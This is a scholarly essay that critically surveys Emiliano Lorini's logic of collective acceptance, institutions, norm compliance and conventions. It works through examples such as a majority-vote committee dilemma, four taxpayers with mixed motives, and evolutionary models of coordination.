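Lorini links acceptance to institutions with two principles. In an informal institution, which has no officials, a fact is true if and only if the members collectively accept it. For example, a word has its meaning in a language because the speakers accept that meaning. In a formal institution, a fact is true if and only if the legislators accept it, as Lorini and Longin (2008) proposed in *A Logical Account of Institutions*. The legal drinking age in France is 18 because the French legal authority accepts that it is.

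The second principle is much more realistic for large institutions. *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics* (Adam, Louis and Demolombe, 2008) summarises an early version of the logic and points out that, in that version, every agent is always aware of every institutional fact. This may be true of the rules of a children's game, but certainly not of a tax code.

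Institutions also have constitutive rules, under which one thing counts as another. For instance, raising a hand counts as voting at a meeting. In *Entités institutionnelles et attitudes mentales*, Ouzilou reports Friedrich Hayek's view that nobody could define voting by the physiology of an arm movement, because whether the movement is a vote depends on what the people involved think it is. In the early logic that Adam and colleagues describe, φ counts as ψ in an institution when "if φ, then ψ" is true in that institution but not in every institution.

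This definition is too broad. Suppose the members of a republic accept that Paul is not a king. They then also accept "if Paul is a king, he owns the moon", because the logic treats a conditional as true whenever its first half is false. If the members of some other institution do not accept this conditional, the definition implies that, in the republic, Paul's being a king counts as his owning the moon.

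Obligations and permissions depend on acceptance too. A standard definition of obligation, due to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, adds a symbol for "there has been a violation". An action is then obligatory in an institution if failing to do it counts as a violation there. Lorini also distinguishes weak from strong permission. As these terms are usually used, an action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it.

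Lorini compares the principle for formal institutions to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule of recognition, the ultimate rule officials use to decide which other rules are valid. Italian officials, for example, accept that a norm is valid if parliament has promulgated it and the official gazette has published it.

Hart's test and Lorini's principle are similar but can give different answers. Suppose a parliament passed and published a law in 1890 that everyone has since forgotten. It is still law by Hart's test, but not by Lorini's principle, because today's legislators do not know it exists and so do not accept it.

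The principle also depends on who the legislators are, which the logic takes as given. If two rival governments each accept that they are the legislature, the logic provides no way to choose between them. A rule that gives somebody the power to legislate doesn't help, because that rule is valid only if the legislators accept it. The natural solution is to apply the informal principle first. People, or at least officials, accept without any formal procedure that certain others make the law, and the rules those others accept are then valid.

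### Is acceptance an aggregate?

Lorini calls collective acceptance a kind of aggregate attitude, because a vote can produce it, but he also holds that it cannot be reduced to individual attitudes. These claims seem to conflict, since if a majority vote determines what a parliament accepts, we should be able to work out from the votes what it accepts.

The deputies' votes explain how the parliament came to accept the war, but not what its acceptance consists in. If thirty deputies change their minds a week after the vote, the parliament still accepts the war until it votes again. In acceptance logic, the members of a committee can also each accept something separately without accepting it together. Acceptance differs even more from belief. In one of Herzig and Lorini's examples, two children playing a game accept that a broom is a horse while also accepting that neither of them believes it.

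This reply removes the contradiction, but "aggregate" still seems the wrong word. An aggregate summarizes what the members think, whether or not they are aware of it. In acceptance logic, every member of a functioning group accepts what the group accepts, and once Herzig and Lorini add beliefs to the logic, the members also have a common belief that the group accepts it. Group acceptance is therefore much closer to List's definition of a common attitude, with acceptance in place of belief. List also defines a third category, corporate attitudes, which belong to a group organized as an agent in its own right. Lorini does not use this category, although a parliament seems a good example.

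### Three voters

Majority voting causes a more serious problem. In Herzig and Lorini's version, a committee admits a student to a PhD program if and only if she is good at mathematics (p) and good at written English (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three voters is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". If the committee accepts all three majority verdicts, it accepts a contradiction. In acceptance logic, this means that its members are not functioning as a committee.

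Hakli and Negri report that Lorini, Longin and colleagues consider majority rule as a possible axiom. Herzig and Lorini warn against adopting it, and prove that if it held for every group, any two agents could impose their view on everyone. They assume that every set of agents functions as members of the institution, and that everyone accepts that the two jointly hold the view. The two are a majority of any group of three that includes them, so the third member has to accept their view. Those three are a majority of a group of five, those five of a group of nine, and so on. Ten such steps are enough to reach every member of an assembly of 577.

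Majority rule is safer when treated as a principle that a particular institution accepts for particular questions, but the contradiction can still arise if the committee votes on everything. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (Herzig, de Lima and Lorini, 2009) therefore adds public announcements to the logic. The voters announce their views on p and q, and the committee infers its decision from the results. Hakli and Negri object that the committee stays consistent only because of a technical choice to keep worlds in the model after the group has ruled them out.

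Hakli and Negri's simpler proposal is that the committee should apply majority rule only to the questions it decides to vote on. If it votes on p and q, it admits the student, and if it votes on admission, it rejects her. They acknowledge that this leaves the real dilemma in place, because the choice of question determines the result and the committee cannot use logic to make that choice.

Hakli and Negri also find a conflict that arises with a single question. Suppose two deputies accept a war and a third accepts that it is wrong. If majority rule makes the parliament accept the war, the third axiom in the table makes the dissenter accept it too, so she accepts a contradiction. This happens because "accept" means voting for a view in one place and going along with the result in another. They suggest using separate operators, or a logic in which views can change over time. The survey's own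 parliament avoids the contradiction because its dissenters only *believe* that the war is wrong, but then the logic needs another way to represent their votes.

### Rules in equilibrium

Even a rule that everyone accepts may have little effect on what people do. By Lorini's principle, a speed limit that legislators accept is law even if every driver ignores it. Acceptance logic has no operator for preferences, so it cannot explain why people follow some rules and ignore others.

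The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala put this question at the center of their theory. They define institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do. Suppose two herders each graze their cattle on their own side of a river, because crossing it would start a fight. On this account, calling the land "property" gives a convenient name to the rules about who may use it, and we can translate the constitutive rule for property into ordinary rules about what to do.

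This is a better explanation of why institutions last. However, the herders could have settled on many other borders, and the theory needs something to explain why they chose the river. An acceptance theorist can answer that if the herders' village accepts the river as the border, each herder has a reason to expect the other to stop there. Acceptance would then help select the equilibrium, and incentives would keep people in it. The two accounts are compatible on this reading, and Lorini already explains conventions by people's expectations of one another.

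Hédoin (2021), in *The Beliefs-Rules-Equilibrium Account of Institutions*, also gives the participants' views a role within an equilibrium theory. He rejects Guala's functionalism and argues that it is futile to look for the constitutive features of money or the family in general. He thinks we can at best learn which rules the participants in a specific institution consider essential.

A more direct challenge comes from *Against acceptance theories of social norms* (2025), which argues against the claim that a rule is a social norm in a community only if the members generally accept it. A norm that everybody privately dislikes but follows because they think the others support it is a difficult case for that claim. It is less of a problem for Lorini, whose agents can accept as members of a group what they reject in private.

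### Facts that nobody accepts

The philosopher Amie Thomasson has objected that some social facts hold even though nobody accepts them. A society can be in a recession, or be racist, without anyone in it having the concept of a recession or of racism. Acceptance theorists can reply that such facts are consequences of what people do within institutions, whereas their theory is about the statuses that institutions confer, such as being money or being a judge.

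That reply does not cover a perfect forgery. Suppose everyone, including the legislators, believes a forged banknote is genuine. They accept that it is money, so it is money by either of Lorini's principles. But they also accept that only notes from the central bank are money, and this note did not come from there. The sensible answer is that acceptance settles the general rule, while the facts settle whether a particular note satisfies it. On this view, the forgotten law of 1890 would also still count as law.

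To give this answer, Lorini would have to weaken his principles, which make every institutional fact depend directly on acceptance. He could count ψ as true in an institution when some φ is actually true and the members accept "if φ, then ψ", provided that accepting this "if" means accepting a real connection between the two facts. With an "if" that is true whenever φ is false, the members, who all accept that the note is not forged, would also accept "if the note is forged, Paul owns the moon". Since the note is in fact forged, it would then be true in the institution that Paul owns the moon.

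## How norms act back on agents, and the problems left open

People can accept a rule without it affecting what they do. Lorini therefore ends his survey by returning from institutions to individual minds and asking how a norm influences an agent's decisions. The agent must first recognize the norm, which means believing that it exists and that not conforming would be a violation.

Lorini defines a convention partly by a common belief in the group. Each member believes whatever is common belief, so every member recognizes the convention. A law, however, can apply to people who don't recognize it. A 17-year-old tourist in France may not know that the drinking age there is 18. If she orders lemonade because she likes it, she conforms to the law by accident.

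*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests that newcomers adopt existing norms by observing what people sanction. On this theory, a behavior is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. A norm's force comes from many people applying it in a similar way, so it doesn't depend on what any one person knows. This is compatible with Lorini's condition, because the drinking age still applies to the tourist who doesn't know about it, even though it can't influence what she orders.

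### Making a norm one's own

Once an agent recognizes a norm, it can affect her decision through its consequences, such as a fine, or she can internalize it, so that it becomes one of her own moral values. According to Lorini, an agent will internalize a norm if she believes that her group has it and identifies herself as a member of that group. For example, a citizen with a sense of national identity comes to feel that she ought to pay her country's taxes.

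As stated, this makes internalization automatic, which can't be right. A patriotic American in 1850 could know that the law required people to return escaped slaves, identify strongly with her country, and still think the law was wicked. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes a more plausible process, in which an agent has to accept a norm before internalizing it. She can reject the norm if it conflicts with one she already has or if following it would burden her too much.

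The patriot is also a problem for moral relativism, which Lorini presents as one possible account of where values come from, alongside innate principles such as fairness. In the version he describes, moral judgments are true or false only relative to an agreement within some group. If the relevant group is her country, and her country agrees on the law, then her judgment that the law is wrong is false. A relativist can answer that she is appealing to a different group, such as her church, or to a deeper principle that her country also accepts. But the relativist then needs to explain which agreement counts, and choosing one because it condemns slavery explains little.

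The model doesn't need relativism, because people may get most of their values from their group whether or not the group's agreement makes those values correct. In *A Logic of Evaluation* (2021), Lorini points out that people who share the same ultimate principles can have different values. For example, Ann and Bob both deplore unfairness, but Ann thinks a fair act maximizes total utility, while Bob thinks it maximizes the utility of the worst off.

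### Four taxpayers

An agent *follows* a norm if she chooses an action knowing that it conforms to the norm. She *complies* with it if conforming is also her goal. Suppose a woman takes a salaried job because it is close to home, knowing that her employer will deduct the tax she owes. She follows the tax law but doesn't comply with it, because paying tax wasn't her goal.

Lorini then distinguishes ethical from opportunistic compliance. In ethical compliance, the agent's goal of conforming depends on her moral values and not on her desires, while in opportunistic compliance it depends on her desires, typically to avoid punishment or blame, and not on her values. His footnotes explain the first definition counterfactually. An ethical complier would still have the goal if her desires were different, but could lose it if she reconsidered her values. An opportunist would keep the goal if her values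 changed, but could lose it if her desires did.

Lorini defines a goal as something the agent prefers, other things being equal. An opportunist who pays only to avoid a fine would rather keep her money if the fine were the same whether or not she paid. Paying is therefore not her goal, so under Lorini's definitions she follows the norm without complying with it. To count her as complying, Lorini needs a second kind of goal, one that an agent adopts as a means to something else.

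Even with that repair, the two kinds leave out many ordinary taxpayers. Suppose four people each owe 2,000 euros, and anyone caught evading the tax pays 10,000. Suppose also that the weight of a person's honesty, including her moral sensitivity, can be expressed as a sum of money. She pays the tax if this sum plus the expected penalty is more than 2,000 euros.

| | Weight of honesty | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Would pay without the fear | Would pay without the honesty |
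|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 3,000 | 10% | 1,000 | yes | no |
| Omar | 500 | 30% | 3,000 | no | yes |
| Clara | 3,000 | 30% | 3,000 | yes | yes |
| David | 1,500 | 10% | 1,000 | no | no |

All four pay. Nora complies ethically and Omar opportunistically. Clara fears the penalty and cares about honesty, and either motive alone would be enough to make her want to pay. She isn't an opportunist, because she would still want to pay if she stopped fearing the penalty, and she isn't an ethical complier, because she would still want to pay if she stopped caring about honesty. David also fits neither kind, because he needs both motives to want to pay.

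Clara resembles the taxpayer Lorini himself uses to introduce internalization, who pays partly to avoid punishment and partly because she feels a moral obligation. Clara is also just as honest as Nora. If the government tripled its audits, Nora would no longer count as complying ethically under these definitions, even though her values had not changed. It would be better to record separately whether each motive is sufficient, as the last two columns do, and distinguish four kinds of compliance.

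These calculations rest on a generous reading of the tests, in which they only remove a motive. Taken literally, "different desires" could include a desperate need for 2,000 euros, and then even Nora might evade. Only values strong enough to outweigh any desire would pass, which is the extreme case in Lorini's 2016 logic.

The tests also assume that we can change one motive without affecting the other. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole on how a weak financial incentive can crowd out a moral one. If the threat of a penalty reduces the value David places on honesty to 1,500, he might pay without that threat.

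Some people's compliance depends mainly on their beliefs. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people comply with social norms to the extent that they believe others do. Such a taxpayer might stop paying when she learns that her neighbors evade taxes, even though her desires and values haven't changed, and neither of Lorini's tests would detect the reason.

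### The missing model

In 2017, Lorini wrote that no formal model distinguished following a norm from complying with it, or the two kinds of compliance from each other. This left his theory with logics for how attitudes support institutions, but none for the different ways institutions influence attitudes.

The compliance models Lorini cites mostly dealt with other questions. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge studied which properties of a system survive when some agents break its norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan designed a programming language for agents that weigh their goals against norms and sanctions. Criado and colleagues came closer, with agents that decide based on self-interest, enforcement and internalized emotions, and can weight these factors differently.

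*Punish and Voice*, a 2013 agent-based study that the survey doesn't cite, also combined two motives. Its simulated agents played the same public-good game as people in a laboratory, and the agents' willingness to comply depended on both the norm's salience and instrumental reasoning. So models with more than one motive already existed, but there was no logic for identifying which motive a particular act of compliance depends on. Lorini's 2016 logic, which separates desires from moral values, contained much of what such a logic would need.

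Lorini's later work supplies some further parts. "Norms in action" (2018), his chapter in a handbook of legal reasoning, uses a logic of choice and time to define responsibility and influence, and then adds obligations. Lorini and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor had already studied influence in *Influence and Responsibility* (2015), which defines the responsibility an agent bears for causing somebody else's violation. This would cover an accountant who gets a client to evade tax, but it doesn't address the open problem of why somebody conforms.

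*A Logic of Evaluation* is more relevant because it has an operation for acquiring a value. The formula

[+<sub>J</sub>ψ]φ

means that φ is true after every agent in the group J has added ψ to her values. Since agents in this logic compare worlds by which of their values each one satisfies, a new value changes their preferences.

Internalizing a norm gives an agent a new value, which can break a tie between two options or make them incomparable, but can never reverse a preference. Suppose a taxpayer's only value is providing for her family. She prefers to evade tax because that leaves the family with more money. If she also comes to value paying her taxes, each option satisfies one value that the other doesn't, so the options become incomparable and she may rationally choose either.

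The logic can't express the survey's tests either. Since it leaves out desires, any compliance in it is ethical by default. Testing whether a goal would survive a change of values requires removing a value, which Lorini leaves to future work. The language also has no norms, so agents acquire ψ whether or not their group has a norm requiring it.

Lorini doesn't seem to have filled the gap since. *Publications* (Lorini 2023) lists his work up to May 2023, and the online bibliography *Emiliano Lorini* continues to 2025. No title in either refers to ethical or opportunistic compliance, although a paper could draw the distinction without naming it in the title.

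The difference between following and compliance resembles the one in criminal law between doing something on purpose and doing it knowingly. Jan Broersen's 2011 logic of guilty states of mind, which the survey cites, already dealt with that legal distinction. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramirez Abarca, 2023) added intentions to a STIT logic with knowledge. This approach should also apply to conformity, not only to wrongdoing, and would then cover Lorini's first distinction.

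*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) takes a different approach to the second distinction. Its obligations and permissions apply to an action done for a purpose, so "paying tax to avoid a fine" and "paying tax to be honest" can have different moral statuses. But its definition of obligation is odd, because paying for the sake of honesty is obligatory if withholding payment for the sake of honesty is impermissible. This means the logic doesn't require anyone to have the right motive, even though it can represent one. Omar pays out of fear, but he never withholds payment for the sake of honesty, so he does nothing wrong by this definition.

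Some working systems also have internalized norms. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), agents built on language models store the norms they accept in a database of personal norms and are instructed to consider these norms as well as their goals when they plan. The researchers count the agents that have accepted a norm separately from those that act on it. Because goals and norms are separate inputs, one could run something close to Lorini's tests by deleting a norm or changing a goal and having the agent plan again.

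None of these appears to draw both of Lorini's distinctions in one model. The gap looks fairly easy to fill, but a logic that copied the survey's definitions could not represent Clara or David.

### Telling motives apart from behavior

We can't remove one of a person's values to see how their behavior changes, so we have to infer their motives from their choices. Researchers are now trying to automate this inference. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) estimate how much weight an agent gives to each of several values.

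In their running example, a driver chooses between a short, congested route through the city and a longer highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway. The learning algorithms infer the weights from such choices.

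The tax example shows a problem with this. Omar and Clara both pay when the chance of getting caught is 30 percent, so an observer can't tell their motives from their payments. If the chance fell to 10 percent, Clara would still pay but Omar would evade, so an observer who saw both situations could tell them apart. Nora and David both pay at 10 percent, so the observer could distinguish them only by seeing what they do below 5 percent, where David evades and Nora still pays.

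Even with such data, the method couldn't classify the four in Lorini's terms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that values drive choices and that anything else only breaks ties. They don't represent norms explicitly, and they treat a sanction as just another state that an action may lead to. Omar's fear of the penalty would have to appear as a value, such as wealth, if it appeared at all. The method could then learn that Omar cares more about wealth than Clara does, but it would no longer distinguish a desire from a moral value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note the familiar problem that many reward functions can explain the same behavior.

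*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) keeps norms separate from values and estimates how a simulated player weighs the two when dividing a sum of money. But its agents pick up norms by copying one another, as when someone works overtime because her colleagues do, against her own values. This separates her values from her group's habits, but not from her desires, as Lorini's distinction requires.

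Experiments are more promising because the experimenter can vary the penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tests penalties, authority and social norms as rival explanations of why AI agents comply. If an agent responds only to penalties, it should comply more when they are larger or more likely, and the wording of the rule shouldn't matter. That is a reasonable test for an opportunist like Omar. An agent that doesn't respond to penalties is harder to interpret, since it might have internalized the rule or might obey whoever issued it.

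### Conventions with and without beliefs

The survey's other open problem concerns conventions. Lorini uses the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which a regularity is a convention in a group only if the members expect one another to conform to it and have a common belief that they do. In Britain, for example, each driver expects the others to keep left because, and as long as, she expects them to expect everyone to keep left.

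Lorini first presents this condition as necessary and, in his conclusion, as sufficient too. It can't be sufficient, because people commonly believe that everyone will go on breathing, and breathing isn't a convention. Lewis also required that people prefer to conform if the others do, and that some other regularity would have worked as well.

Lorini's example of opportunistic compliance is the European rule against eating most foods with one's fingers. A diner might happily use his fingers if nobody minded, but he follows the rule because other people would disapprove if he didn't. The rule is therefore closer to an enforced norm than to Lewis's kind of convention, such as driving on the left. A driver wants to keep left when everyone else does, even if nobody would blame her for keeping right, because she doesn't want to crash.

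Evolutionary game theorists explain conventions without assuming that people have expectations about each other's expectations. In models that Peyton Young and, separately, Kandori, Mailath and Rob published in 1993, members of a population repeatedly play a coordination game. They mostly choose whatever does best against the others' observed behavior, but occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose a village of 100 people can use either of two messaging apps. Two people who both use the better app get 4 each, and two who both use the plainer app get 3 each. If they use different apps, the user of the better one gets 0 and the user of the plainer one gets 2, because the plainer app can also send ordinary text messages. If a fraction q of the village uses the better app, choosing it pays when

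4q > 2q + 3(1 − q), or q > 3/5.

If everyone uses the better app, slightly more than 40 simultaneous mistakes will make the rest switch to the plainer one. Switching back takes more than 60. When mistakes are rare and independent, the switch back is far less likely, so in the long run the village nearly always uses the plainer app, although everyone would be better off with the other. Game theorists call the plainer app the risk-dominant choice. With driving, both sides of the road are equally good, so the models predict that drivers will settle on one side, but not which one.

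Nobody in the village needs beliefs about what anyone else believes, which is why Lorini says that the two approaches have not been reconciled. For Lewis, a convention requires mutual expectations as well as a regularity. People may form those expectations because they made an agreement, one option stands out or an option worked before. The evolutionary models explain how a regularity arises by trial and error, but they treat the regularity as the whole convention. The agents in Young's model have beliefs of a sort, since they estimate what others will do from what others did, but they have no beliefs about one another's beliefs.

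Later models have narrowed the gap. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (2021) combines evolutionary game theory with models of social influence. In its model, people see one another's actions but must guess one another's attitudes and beliefs, and actions, personal norms and beliefs all change together. The model also addresses which norms people internalize, so it bears on both of Lorini's open problems. *Co-evolution of conditional cooperation and social norm* (2023) includes expectations about what others do and about what others think one ought to do, and criticizes two widely used earlier models for omitting them. *Modelling social norms* reviews a family of models in which personal norms count alongside material payoffs, and connects them with models of how beliefs change.

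Lorini's statement that evolutionary models ignore the epistemic side is therefore out of date, at least for social norms. But these models mainly address cooperation, where people are tempted to let others do the work, rather than coordination problems such as choosing a side of the road. Expectations about others' opinions also fall far short of common belief, which requires that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

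To connect the evolutionary models with Lewis's account, one would have to show how learning in those models could produce common belief. Lorini's example of robots that need to see each other seeing the red light suggests one way. Drivers on a busy road see the others keep left, and they also see that the others can see this. But in Young's model, each player learns from her own sample of past games and has no information about what the other players have seen.
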